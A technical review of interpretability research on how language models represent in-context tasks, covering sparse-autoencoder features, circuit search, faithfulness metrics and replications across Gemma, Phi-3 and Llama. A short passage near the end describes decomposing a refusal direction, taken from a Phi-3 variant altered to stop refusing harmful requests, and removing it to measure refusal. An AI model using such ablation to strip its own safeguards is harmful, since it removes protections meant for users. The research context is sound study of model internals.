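In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of finding a task inside a model. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, 14 simple tasks, and prompts that mark each input with "Q:" and each output with "A:". At every formatting token, they trained a linear classifier to identify the task from the activation. They also copied the activation to the same token in a zero-shot prompt and checked whether the model then performed the task.

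Once the prompt contained one complete example, the classifiers identified the task almost perfectly at every formatting token. Copying the activation induced the task reliably only at the colon after "A", just before the answer. At the other tokens, accuracy after copying was close to zero on most tasks. Task information is therefore present through much of the prompt, but activations that can induce the task by themselves appear mainly just before the model produces an answer.

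Accuracy also stayed high among nine list tasks with a shared vocabulary, including choosing the first, middle or last of five words, so the classifiers must have picked up more than the kind of word in those cases. Other tasks could be easy to identify by their vocabulary. For example, a feature for capital cities would identify the capitals task.

The two forms of task information also overlap. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the researchers trained a classifier on the other formatting tokens and applied it to the final colon. It identified every task correctly except list operations, where it was right about 75–80% of the time. Copying activations from the colon after "Q" to the final colon could also partly induce a task. A token's activation can thus contain useful task information even if copying it to the same place in another prompt has no effect.

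Li and colleagues tested formatting tokens, not outputs, so their results don't show directly whether detection features can induce a task or only identify it. The results do make it less surprising that uncleaned output vectors failed, since the information at an output may need further processing before it can induce a task. They also make activity on outputs weaker evidence of a special role, because a classifier can identify the task at many other tokens too.

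## Tracing the circuit from the demonstrations to the query

A task-detection feature is active on the outputs of the demonstrations, and a task-execution feature is active on the arrow where the model answers. To learn how information gets from one to the other, Kharlapenko and colleagues searched Gemma 1 2B for a circuit, a set of features and links between them that accounts for most of the model's performance on a task.

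Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed the method for simpler behaviour, such as choosing between "has" and "have" after "The girls that the teacher sees". Their circuits for this task include features that detect a plural subject and later features that promote the matching form of the verb. The method treats the SAE as part of the model by writing each activation as

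$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

where $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The two sides are equal, so the model's output stays the same, but a researcher can now change one feature activation $f_i$ and leave the others alone. Each feature activation is a node of the circuit, and so is each error term.

### Estimating the effect of every node

The importance of a node $a$ is its indirect effect on some measure $m$ of the output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer:

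$$\text{IE}(m; a) = m\big(x \mid do(a = a')\big) - m(x)$$

The notation $do(a = a')$ means running the model on the prompt $x$ while setting $a$ to $a'$. Marks and colleagues often take $a'$ from a contrasting prompt. For example, to measure a feature's effect on the choice between "is" and "are" after "The teacher", they set the feature to its activation on "The teachers". If there is no natural contrast, they ablate $a$ by setting $a' = 0$.

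An exact calculation requires a separate run of the model for every node. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate based on the slope of $m$:

$$\text{IE}(m; a) \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a)$$

One backward pass through the model gives the slope of the log-probability with respect to every node's activation. If a feature has an activation of 4 and each unit of activation raises the log-probability by 0.5, the estimated effect of ablating the feature is to lower the log-probability by 2.

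This assumes that the slope stays constant as the activation falls to zero. Suppose the model is choosing between two answers, and a feature with activation $a$ gives the correct one a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-a})$. At $a = 4$ the probability is 98%, so a small change in $a$ makes almost no difference, but ablating the feature would reduce the probability to 50%.

| Method | Fall in log-probability |
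|---|---|
| Exact ablation | 0.67 |
| Attribution patching | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.77 |

Integrated gradients averages the slope at ten points between the two values of $a$, so it includes the steeper part of the curve. Marks and colleagues used it because they found that attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but tended to underestimate effects in the earliest layers. Kharlapenko and colleagues used attribution patching, which requires less compute.

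The circuit then consists of all nodes whose average estimated effect exceeds a chosen threshold in magnitude.

This selection method scores each node separately. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, a forum report on extending the method to larger models, argues that this overlooks nodes that matter only in combination. For instance, if either of two antonym features is enough for the task, ablating one changes little, and the threshold may exclude both. Kharlapenko and colleagues often saw several competing features for the same task, so their circuits could well be missing such nodes.

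### Adapting the method to in-context learning

The agreement sentences all follow a template, so Marks and colleagues could give each feature a separate node at every position. For text without a template, they summed each feature's effects over all positions. Kharlapenko and colleagues took an intermediate approach, using one node for each combination of a feature and a token type. For example, the antonym detection feature 11050 has one node for all the outputs in a prompt and another for all the arrows. This separates the roles a feature plays at different tokens, so the team can ablate it in only one role.

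They also changed the measure $m$. The original method would use only the log-probability of the last output, but with this measure, features relevant to the task often had strongly negative effects on the other pairs in the prompt. The team suggests two possible reasons. The gradients may have faded before they reached the earlier pairs, or the model may have predicted the last output mostly with circuits that copy from earlier text, which are very active in such repetitive prompts. They therefore counted every output except the first:

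$$m = \sum_{k=2}^{K} \log p\big(y_k \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{k-1}, y_{k-1}, x_k\big)$$

When the model predicts $y_1$, it has no earlier example from which to infer the task. All later outputs depend on the task, so including them gives task features more weight relative to copying. Including them also favours early demonstrations, because in a prompt with 16 pairs the first output can affect 15 later predictions, while the fifteenth can affect only one.

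The last change is that Kharlapenko and colleagues ablated a node by setting it to zero, because a sparse feature is usually inactive. In the agreement experiments, Marks and colleagues had set it to its average value over the data. An average is also a poor choice here because an execution feature for antonyms should be active in every antonym prompt. Setting it to its average over those prompts would leave the instruction to give the opposite in place.

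Zero ablation also removes everything else the prompts have in common, so the circuit must include features for arrows, line breaks and repeated pairs just to keep the model working. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* uses average values instead for this reason, as the discussion below it explains. With averages, its circuits for predicting the output of Python code don't need features for "this is Python".

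### How much performance the circuit keeps

To evaluate a circuit $C$, the team ablates every node outside it and calculates its faithfulness:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit, with all nodes ablated. Suppose the log-probability of the correct output is −1 for the full model, −6 for the empty circuit and −3 for the circuit under test. Its faithfulness is $(-3 + 6)/(-1 + 6) = 0.6$.

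| | Log-probability | Probability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | −1 | 37% | 1 |
| Circuit | −3 | 5% | 0.6 |
| Empty circuit | −6 | 0.2% | 0 |

Faithfulness is measured on a logarithmic scale, so a score of 0.6 can correspond to a large loss in probability. In this example, the full model makes the correct answer more than seven times as probable as the circuit does. The circuit would need a faithfulness of 0.86 to keep half of the full model's probability.

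Kharlapenko and colleagues estimated the effects on one batch of prompts and measured faithfulness on another batch from the same task. They limited the search to layers 10 to 17, with the 18 layers numbered from 0. These are the average results:

| Test | Nodes needed |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness of 0.6, ablating in layers 10–17 | 500 |
| Faithfulness of 0.6, ablating only in layers 11–12 | 10–60 |
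| Removing a circuit's top nodes until the task breaks | several hundred |

The first result is similar to what Marks and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement, where 500 nodes explained most of the performance of Gemma 2 2B and 100 were enough for the much smaller Pythia-70M. But the counts aren't directly comparable, because one of Kharlapenko and colleagues' nodes can cover a feature at every output in the prompt, and zero ablation requires more nodes for generic features.

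The count for layers 11 and 12 is much smaller partly because the other layers stay intact. Ablation in eight layers removes some information at each layer, so later layers receive less. The result still suggests that relatively few features matter in the two layers that contain the detection and execution features.

Breaking a task required removing several hundred nodes, whereas Marks and colleagues needed to remove only tens. Competing features could explain the difference, and so could inaccurate estimates that rank important nodes too low. The number of demonstrations in the prompt doesn't explain it, because removing a pooled node removes the feature from all of them at once.

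A circuit could also reach a faithfulness of 0.6 without preserving the whole task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model gives the correct capital a log-probability of −0.5 and the empty circuit gives it −10. A circuit with no information about which capital belongs to which country could divide the probability equally among 50 capitals, which would give the correct one a log-probability of −3.9 and the circuit a faithfulness of 0.64.

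### Damage to other tasks

To test whether each task has its own circuit, the team ablated the nodes with the largest effects on one task until its faithfulness fell to 0.3. They then measured how much the same ablation reduced faithfulness on every other task. The drop was mostly limited to the original task, except among closely related tasks, such as different translation tasks, or naming a person's language and naming a location's language.

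This is better evidence than negative steering that the model relies on task-specific features, because there is no steering scale to choose and every ablation damages its own task by the same amount. The separation is also much clearer than the one Li and Subramani found among whole attention heads and MLP blocks, though they used different tasks and models.

Some of the separation between tasks may come from vocabulary alone. A feature for capital cities is inactive in a prompt about antonyms, so ablating it there has no effect, whether or not it represents a task. The list tasks are a harder test because they use the same words. If ablating the circuit for "first element" left "last element" intact, the important nodes would have to represent more than the words in the list.

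### Ablating detection features to weaken execution features

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested the proposed route most directly with individual features. For each task, they took the detection feature and the execution feature with the strongest steering effects. They ablated the detection feature's direction in prompts with demonstrations and measured how far the execution feature's activation fell. They repeated this for all combinations of tasks.

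The ablation kept the attention patterns fixed. An attention head determines how much weight to give each earlier token, then collects a weighted sum of information from those tokens. With fixed weights, removing a detection feature from "cold" can change what the arrow receives from "cold", but not how much attention "cold" gets. This rules out a shift in attention as the reason the execution feature weakens. It also means the test cannot measure any role that detection features normally have in attracting attention to the outputs.

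In Gemma 2 2B, that omission might not matter much. Bakalova and colleagues replaced the information that determines how the final separator distributes its attention over the outputs with information from other prompts for the same task. Accuracy barely changed on any of their five tasks. The attention apparently doesn't depend on the particular words in the demonstrations, though it could still differ between tasks.

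Ablating detection features substantially reduced the activation of the corresponding execution features. Ablating the detection features for one translation task also affected the execution features for others, which suggests that the translation tasks share part of their circuitry. This evidence supports the proposed link better than the circuit alone does, because it does not depend on estimated effects or on a loss that the team optimised.

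The links were unusually weak for two tasks, person to profession and present tense to "-ing" form. The profession link is plausibly weak because ablating the journalist feature would leave the detectors for other professions intact. The "-ing" result is harder to explain, since its detection feature responds to "-ing" forms in general and should be active on almost every output. The model may have a second feature that does the same thing, or the execution feature may receive its information in another way. Kharlapenko and colleagues leave both cases for further investigation. A natural next step would be to ablate several output features together, which would show whether the model has a backup.

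As in the cross-task test, the effects between unrelated tasks may be low partly because the antonym detector is inactive on lists of capitals, so ablating it there changes nothing. A better control would ablate an unrelated feature that is equally active on the same outputs. The test also measures the effect only on the execution feature, not on the answer. To test the whole chain, researchers could ablate the detection feature, restore the execution feature to its original activation, and check whether the task loss recovers. If it did, most of the detection feature's influence would go through that execution feature; otherwise, the outputs must also affect the answer by other routes.

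### The antonym circuit

The paper includes one high-scoring part of the antonym circuit as an example. In the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", it would work as follows:

1. Detection feature 11050 is active on "cold" and "small", the outputs that complete a pair of opposites.
2. Attention carries this information to the arrow, where it activates a feature in the SAE for attention outputs.
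3. That attention feature contributes to execution features on the arrow. Some are in the transcoder, which stands in for the MLP, and others are in the residual stream.
4. Later layers use the execution features, together with information about "fast", to produce "slow".

The published example does not include the last step. The circuit also omits most of what happens before the first step. The model must already have related "cold" to "hot" for feature 11050 to be active.

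To find the links between nodes, Kharlapenko and colleagues estimated how much an earlier feature $u$ affects $m$ through a later feature $d$:

$$\text{link}(u \to d) \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial u} \cdot u$$

The team estimated the links' effects without fully ablating them, and these estimates may be poor for the attention and transcoder features that connect detection to execution. When the team compared estimated effects with real ones, the estimates for these two kinds of dictionary were adequate only in the last third of the model, which starts at layer 12, and the detection features come from layer 11. The ablation test checks the endpoints directly, but the particular attention and MLP features between them are less certain.

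### Missing layers and error nodes

Attribution patching's estimates for all the dictionaries combined correlated poorly with the real effects before layer 6. Marks and colleagues had this problem only in the first two layers of a six-layer model. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the quality of their SAEs, the harder tasks or the pooling of tokens. Attribution patching could also contribute, since Marks and colleagues found that integrated gradients worked considerably better in early layers.

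Kharlapenko and colleagues also excluded the early layers because these mainly process particular words, and they were looking for features that represent tasks. They left out ten of the model's 18 layers, so their faithfulness scores apply to less than half of its layers. Marks and colleagues excluded early layers for similar reasons, but left out only a third of the layers.

The SAE at each layer introduces a small error, and together these errors can ruin the model's performance. Adding the error terms back as error nodes solves this, but these nodes are not interpretable. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that they also give an advantage to bad SAEs. The less an SAE reconstructs, the more information its error term contains, and a circuit can include all of that information by adding a single node. If an SAE's features were never active, its error nodes would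 contain everything that varies in the model's activations, so a circuit made only of error nodes could be small and perfectly faithful without explaining anything.

Marks and colleagues found that removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted their models and limited how faithful any circuit could be. Removing those for attention and MLPs did less damage.

Kharlapenko and colleagues rank error nodes together with features, so some of the 500 nodes may be error nodes. The objection applies particularly to their count of 10 to 60 nodes in layers 11 and 12. Later layers get all their information, including the identity of the query, from the residual stream, and a few dozen features can hardly distinguish every country or adjective in the data. Either error nodes carry some of this information, or the circuits reach 0.6 largely by making the right kind of output more likely.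 Calculating faithfulness with and without error nodes, as Marks and colleagues did, would help decide between these explanations. The objection doesn't apply to the steering experiments or to the ablation of individual detection features.

Recent work gives further reasons not to rely on faithfulness alone. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of the same size, found by the same method, on new data. A common faithfulness measure scored the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) describes a hand-built circuit with a faithfulness of 0.956 that reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. Neither study tested circuits for task vectors. But if a circuit with a score near 1 can fail to reproduce most of the model's errors, a score of 0.6 is weak evidence that the circuit works the way the model does. Checking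 whether the antonym circuit gives the same wrong answers as Gemma 1 2B would be an easy addition to the evaluation.

### Links between demonstrations

In the circuit that Kharlapenko and colleagues describe, each output contains information about its own pair, and the arrow combines the outputs. Bakalova and colleagues tested whether these two steps are enough for Gemma 2 2B. They used positions in the prompt as nodes, rather than SAE features, and kept every demonstration separate. Each link is attention from one position to an earlier one. To remove a link, they replaced what the later position receives from the earlier one with activations from a prompt of random words.

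Their simplest circuit, which they call parallel, has links from each input to its own output, and from the outputs and the query to the final separator. They then added links between demonstrations where a task needed them. These are the accuracies with ten demonstrations:

| Task | Full model | Parallel circuit | Circuit chosen for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
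| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Copying a word | 100% | 96% | 96% (parallel) |
| Capitalising a word | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Athlete to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |

The parallel circuit does well on copying and verbs but loses about half of the full model's accuracy on capitals and capitalisation. For capitals, the missing links mostly run from each input to the next input and from each output to the next output. Links between inputs carry the kind of input, such as countries, while those between outputs carry the kind of output and sometimes the task itself. Bakalova and colleagues conclude that the model first contextualises each demonstration using the earlier ones, then aggregates them at the final separator.

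Larger models also need these links, at least for some tasks. In Gemma 2 27B, the parallel circuit reached 80% on capitals, close to the full model's 89%, but only 34% on capitalisation, where the full model reached 100%.

In both accounts, the final position collects task information from the outputs, but the accounts differ on whether each demonstration contributes independently. Kharlapenko and colleagues could not have found the links between demonstrations, because their method pools all outputs into one node, which hides any effect of one output ("cold") on another ("small"). Their exclusion of some layers would probably have hidden it too, since Bakalova and colleagues found that contextualisation happens mostly in the lower half of the model. The accounts could also differ because the circuits come from different models. Bakalova and colleagues describe the earlier circuit as belonging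 to Gemma 2 2B, but it comes from Gemma 1 2B.

Other work suggests that the route varies with the task. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) maps the important positions in Llama 3.1 8B. For converting words to uppercase, most of the important information is at template tokens, while for removing duplicates it is mainly at the outputs. Reversing a list depends on both, and on tokens within the examples. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports that changing the activation at a single position does not control which task a model infers from its demonstrations. This supports ablating a feature at all outputs together, as Kharlapenko and colleagues do, although this hides how the outputs affect one another.

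Bakalova and colleagues also tested ambiguous demonstrations. Some English verbs, such as "put", have the same form in the present and past, so "put → put" could demonstrate either the past tense or copying. When seven of the ten pairs were ambiguous, the full model still gave the past tense 95% of the time, but the parallel circuit fell to 56%. A larger circuit with many links between demonstrations reached 90%.

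The researchers considered two explanations. The ambiguous pairs might take on information from clear ones such as "walk → walked", or the clear pairs might change in response to the ambiguous ones. To find out which was right, they replaced what the final separator reads from one kind of pair with activations from prompts whose pairs were all ambiguous or all clear.

| Pairs replaced | Source of the replacement | Accuracy |
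|---|---|---|
| none | | 90% |
| ambiguous | all pairs ambiguous | 90% |
| ambiguous | all pairs clear | 94% |
| clear | all pairs ambiguous | 2% |
| clear | all pairs clear | 46% |

Replacing the ambiguous pairs did no harm, which is evidence against the first explanation. The last row supports the second. A clear pair from an unambiguous prompt is a valid example of the task, but it works much less well here than one the model processed alongside ambiguous pairs. The representation of "walked" apparently changes so that it can outweigh the pairs that look like copying.

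This would be a good setting for studying detection features. If the past-tense detector responds only to completed past-tense forms, its activation on "walked" should be the same whether the earlier pairs are clear or ambiguous. A higher activation after ambiguous pairs would mean the feature is part of the contextualisation that Bakalova and colleagues found. Measuring this would require separate nodes for each demonstration, but no new dictionaries.

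## Repeating the work on Phi-3, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B

The circuit that links detection features to execution features comes from one model, Gemma 1 2B. Kharlapenko and colleagues report finding execution features across several architectures and scales, but they ran far fewer experiments on Phi-3, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

| Experiment | Gemma 1 2B | Phi-3 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
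| Task vector cleaning | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Steering every task with single execution features | yes | no | yes | no |
| Negative steering | yes | no | no | no |
| Detection features | yes | no | no | no |
| Circuit search | yes | no | no | no |

The team steered Phi-3 with a few individual features but published no comparison across tasks. For Gemma 2 9B, the only evidence is cleaning results, with no texts or steering scores for any particular feature. Nobody has looked for detection features in a second model.

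### Cleaning on four models

The team cleaned task vectors at one layer per model, using five values of the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ for every task. It also retuned the optimiser:

| Model | Layer | Features in the dictionary | Learning rate | Updates without change before stopping | Learning rate × updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 2B | 12 of 18 | the team's own dictionary | 0.15 | 50 | 7.5 |
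| Phi-3 | 18 of 32 | the team's own dictionary | 0.15 | 50 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 of 26 | about 16,000 | 0.3 | 50 | 15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 of 26 | about 65,000 | 0.15 | 50 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 of 42 | about 16,000 or 65,000 | 0.05 | 200 | 10 |

All of these layers are near or somewhat past the middle of the model. In Phi-3, some task vectors start working several layers earlier, but the features are easier to interpret around layer 18, according to the team's 2024 forum post, *Extracting SAE task features for ICL*.

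Cleaning removed 50–80% of the active features while largely keeping the task vectors' effect on the loss. This held for $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 0.025, a 25-fold range, so the method does not depend on finding one exact value. The team compared each cleaned vector with the original using

$$\frac{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{cleaned}}}{L_{\text{zero}}}$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss without steering. If the loss is 6 without steering, 3 with the original vector and 3.3 with the cleaned one, the result is −0.05, a small deterioration. In many cases the result was positive, as it often was in Gemma 1 2B.

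The last column of the table affects how many features survive. The penalty lowers a useless feature's weight by the learning rate at every update, so with a rate of 0.15, the weight can fall by 7.5 over the 50 updates before a run stops. A useless feature that started more than 7.5 above its threshold would still be active at the end of the run if no other feature dropped out in the meantime. The smaller rate for Gemma 2 9B would have made this much more likely if the wait had not also been longer.

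Cleaning worked better with less sparse dictionaries, which allow more active features per activation. A likely reason is that cleaning can only choose among the features the encoder finds, and a less sparse dictionary offers more candidates. But the team measured sparsity as the fraction of features that survive cleaning, which favours dictionaries that start with more active features. If cleaning reduces 20 features to 10 with one dictionary and 100 to 20 with another, the second result looks better (20% remaining against 50%) but leaves twice as many features to interpret.

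Averages over all tasks may also hide failures on a few of them. Still, the sweeps are good evidence that cleaning works on more than one model and with dictionaries from more than one source. They are weaker evidence of what the surviving features represent, because a cleaned vector can lower the loss even if no one can interpret its features.

### Steering Gemma 2 2B

Gemma 2 2B is the only other model with a steering comparison across tasks. Its execution features had no common best scale this time, so the team tried several scales from 30 to 300 for each pair of feature and task. For each feature, they chose the scale that most reduced loss on any one task and used it on all the other tasks.

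These numbers are hard to compare with the scale of 15 in Gemma 1 2B, because the length of the added vector also depends on the length of the feature's direction. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the directions it checked in a Gemma Scope dictionary all have length 1. The team's own training method for Gemma 1 2B may not have kept the directions at a fixed length.

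The features separated the tasks about as well as in Gemma 1 2B, but the rule for choosing the scale can exaggerate this. An invented example shows how:

| Scale | Reduction in loss on task 1 | Reduction in loss on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | 10% |
| 200 | 15% | 38% |

The rule selects a scale of 60, which makes the feature look specific to task 1, although it helps almost as much with task 2 at the right scale. Choosing the best scale separately for each task would avoid this problem. If a feature helped only one task whatever the scale, its specificity could not be due to the choice of scale.

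Selection also inflates the best score. With five scales and 23 tasks, the rule picks the largest of 115 measurements. If a feature did nothing and each measurement had an independent random error of about 2 percentage points, the largest apparent improvement would average about 5 points. Inflation of that size can't explain a large effect, but it could make a weak feature look useful. The usual remedy is to choose the scale on one set of word pairs and measure the effect on another.

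The texts for Gemma 2 2B resemble those for the smaller model's dictionaries. Feature 493, which the team labels a translation feature, is active on a Norwegian title followed by its meaning, "Insekt-Nytt (Insect News)". Feature 16315, for predicting capitals, is active on the word "capital" in "the capital Kabul", just before the city's name, which fits the definition of an execution feature. It could also be a feature for the word "capital" itself, and checking whether it stays inactive on texts about capital punishment or venture capital would help to rule this out. The task prompts don't contain the word, though, so the feature's presence in a cleaned task vector is some evidence that it is for predicting capitals more generally.

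With the wider dictionary, the cleaned vectors seemed to contain more features with a strong effect on their task. The team suspects $\lambda$ was too low. If several features can each induce the task, a weak penalty lets them all remain, while a strong one favours those that lower the loss most per unit of weight. The lower learning rate for this dictionary could have had a similar effect, if the team used the same settings here as in the sweeps.

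The wider dictionary might instead split one general feature into several narrow ones, such as one for opposites of size and another for opposites of temperature. Measuring each feature's effect on individual word pairs could distinguish between these explanations, because narrow features should help with different pairs and redundant ones with the same pairs.

### Circuits with only a few dictionaries

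A full circuit like the one for Gemma 1 2B requires three dictionaries per layer. For 18 layers, that is 54 training runs of about three hours each, or roughly a week on four of Google's TPU v4 chips. A model with 80 layers would need 240 dictionaries, each larger. Gemma Scope already covered every layer of Gemma 2, so training time doesn't explain why the team left those models out of the circuit analysis, but a circuit spread over that many dictionaries is also slow to compute and hard to read.

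*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, published in January 2025, describes an approach for Gemma 2 9B that takes less compute. It uses only four SAEs, all on the residual stream and about ten layers apart. Later layers receive everything through the residual stream, so if an SAE is good enough, its features should contain all the information that the rest of the model needs. The researchers could therefore leave out the error nodes that make other circuits hard to interpret.

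To choose the features, they learned a mask with an on-off switch $m_i$ for every feature at every position in a prompt template:

$$x' = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i \big(m_i f_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{f}_i\big)\, d_i, \qquad m_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta s_i}}$$

A feature with $m_i = 1$ keeps its real activation $f_i$, and one with $m_i = 0$ gets its average activation $\bar{f}_i$ at that position. Gradient descent adjusts $s_i$ so that the margin of the right answer over the wrong one is the same in the circuit as in the full model, with a penalty for using many features. Increasing $\beta$ during training pushes each $m_i$ towards 0 or 1.

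The mask selects all features together. Scoring them separately, as Marks and colleagues do, can keep a useful feature in one dictionary but drop the feature in the next dictionary that would pass on its information. The researchers suspect this is why their masks produced smaller circuits than separate scoring did at the same faithfulness. One circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features.

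This figure isn't comparable with the 500 nodes and 0.6 faithfulness in Gemma 1 2B, because the experiments used different tasks from the 23 in-context ones. The tasks were predicting the output of short Python programs, making a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause, and identifying which of two people receives something. The last task needed many features, since every name has to pass through all four dictionaries. Setting ablated features to their averages instead of zero also allows smaller circuits.

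In one of the Python tasks, the model has to look up a name in a dictionary of ages and predict an error message if the name is missing. The circuit relied on features that detect a repeated word, whether or not the word is a key in the dictionary. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes when the name appeared only as a value, and they tested this with a prompt that used "Ethan" that way. Gemma 2 9B assigned a probability of 66% to a number and only 8% to the correct error message. Nobody has made a comparable prediction from the antonym circuit.

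A trained mask might select features that can do the task but that the model doesn't use. To check this, the researchers ablated random groups of 14 features from a 55-feature agreement circuit, first in the circuit alone and then in the full model. Performance fell by similar amounts in both. When they trained masks with different penalties, the smaller circuits were also contained almost entirely in the larger ones.

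One reader of the report pointed out that skipping layers can miss important intermediate steps. In the extreme case, a single dictionary at the last layer would reproduce the output without explaining how the model computed it. Another reader found that a bug in the code for the average activations adds random error to the values used for ablation. A third asked whether the masks would work as well on neurons as on SAE features.

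Later work on plain neurons partly addresses the last question. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that circuits made of MLP neurons came close to SAE circuits on subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Li and Subramani compared the two kinds of circuit on Gemma 2 2B and found that SAE circuits varied less from example to example on five of six tasks, but were no more specific to a task. A circuit search may therefore be possible without training dictionaries, though the circuits it finds may be less consistent across examples.

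To apply the masks to in-context learning, researchers would have to average over a mixture of tasks, because averaging over antonym prompts alone would preserve the antonym instruction. The four dictionaries might also be too far apart to capture the step from detection to execution, which happens between neighbouring layers in Gemma 1 2B.

### Refusal and sycophancy vectors

The team also tried sparse decomposition on vectors that don't come from in-context tasks, using gradient pursuit instead of cleaning. One of these vectors was a refusal direction, which they extracted from the difference in weights between Phi-3 and a version someone had already modified to stop refusing harmful requests.

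The team used gradient pursuit to approximate this direction with two features. It interprets both as related to refusal and notes that one seems more active on apologies. It removed the resulting direction from the residual stream and measured how often the model still refused, using only 100 samples. It then encoded harmful and harmless prompts separately and subtracted the averages, as Mayne and colleagues recommend. The same two features had the largest differences, which makes them less likely to be an artefact of gradient pursuit.

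Reconstructing the vector worked less well for sycophancy. The original vector made Phi-3 endorse eating candy for every meal, but a three-feature reconstruction produced muddled answers, such as agreeing that this is not a good idea. One of the three features was most active on the correct answer for 56.1% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which Phi-3 itself scores 68.8%. This pattern did not hold on TruthfulQA, another question set. The feature seems to be related more to correct answers in one kind of test than to flattering the user.

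### Newer models and dictionaries

Public dictionaries exist for newer models, including Google's *Gemma Scope 2* for Gemma 3 and others for Llama. But nobody appears to have published results from task vector cleaning, or from the search for detection and execution features, on Gemma 3, Llama or Qwen.

Anyone repeating the steering experiment on Llama will need to check the lengths of the feature directions. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* examined a Llama dictionary in which these lengths range from 0.87 to 2.14. Steering two features at the same nominal scale could therefore add vectors whose lengths differ by a factor of about 2.5.

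Task vectors themselves, without any SAE, do carry over to newer models. Li and colleagues confirmed their main Gemma 3 results on three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. *Can one extract and inject task vectors in language models?* (2026) repeated part of their work on smaller Gemma 3 models. It expresses the accuracy with a task vector as a share of the accuracy with demonstrations:

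| | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 models, by number of parameters | 4 to 27 billion | 270 million to 4 billion |
| Language tasks, such as antonyms and translation | 80–90% | 74–115% |
| Algorithmic tasks, such as counting and reversing lists | 35–45% | 15–28% |

The replication used only 20 test examples per task and always inserted the vector at the middle layer, which may explain some of the lower scores. But the gap between the two kinds of task is large in both studies. Cleaning starts from a task vector, so it probably won't help much when that vector is weak, as it is for counting or list reversal. Of the 23 tasks that Kharlapenko and colleagues used, 20 are about facts, grammar, word relations or translation, where task vectors tend to work well.

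Some results on Llama bear on where detection features act. Cho and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Toward Efficient Sparse Autoencoder-Guided Steering for Improved In-Context Learning*, steered instruction-tuned models on four classification datasets. They looked for features whose activation at the last token changed consistently when the prompt repeated the query, which tends to improve the answer. Then they added a combination of these features either at every token or only at the labels of the demonstrations. The scores are averages of accuracy and F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms:

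| Model | No steering | Every token | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.49 | 72.04 | 73.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.54 | 78.04 | 80.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.98 | 75.51 | 77.19 |

Labels are the outputs of the demonstrations, so this supports the idea that outputs are an effective place to influence in-context learning. It doesn't show that the features detect a task. Cho and Hockenmaier chose the features at the last token and allowed a negative steering strength when it worked better on the development data, so steering could subtract a feature that was more active with the better prompt.

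### Tasks with longer answers

Almost all the evidence for task features comes from one-word answers. The exception is the sentence translation test on Phi-3, which had no unsteered baseline.

Li and colleagues studied longer answers without SAEs. Their tasks included giving the opposites of three words, reversing a list, and applying a different operation to each item in a list. A single task vector could support an answer of several words, but its influence faded when the answer had independent parts. Tasks that required tracking a changing state relied on information spread over more tokens. On two counting tasks, even vectors from prompts with 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of the ordinary accuracy, although the answers were short.

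This suggests that adding an execution feature at a single arrow may not be enough for a longer answer. The antonym feature might have to become active again before each new opposite. A simple way to test this without steering would be to record the feature's activation throughout a three-word answer.

Hao and colleagues used SAE features to choose demonstrations for two tasks with longer answers. When the task was to write a sentence from given words, their method improved BLEU-4, which measures overlap with reference sentences, by 0.6 to 0.9 points over the best alternative. On school math problems, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of correct final answers by 3.2 percentage points. The method weights up to 1,024 features in Gemma 2 2B and up to 4,096 in Llama, and uses them to find demonstrations similar to the query. The results show that SAE features contain useful information about such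 tasks, but they do not identify a small set of features that makes the model carry them out.

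## Whether a task feature has the same effect in every prompt

The steering results for execution features are averages over many word pairs. A feature that lowers the average loss might help with every pair, or help a lot with some and hurt others. "The same effect" is also ambiguous for a task such as antonyms. It could mean that a feature makes the same words more likely in every prompt, or that it makes the correct word more likely, which is a different word each time. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly measured whether a feature makes the same words more likely.

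### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which track the model's input, from output features, which change its output. To classify a feature, they first apply the logit lens. They normalise the feature's direction and multiply it by the matrix that turns the model's final residual stream into a score, or logit, for every word in the vocabulary. The 20 words with the highest logits form the feature's word list $\ell$.

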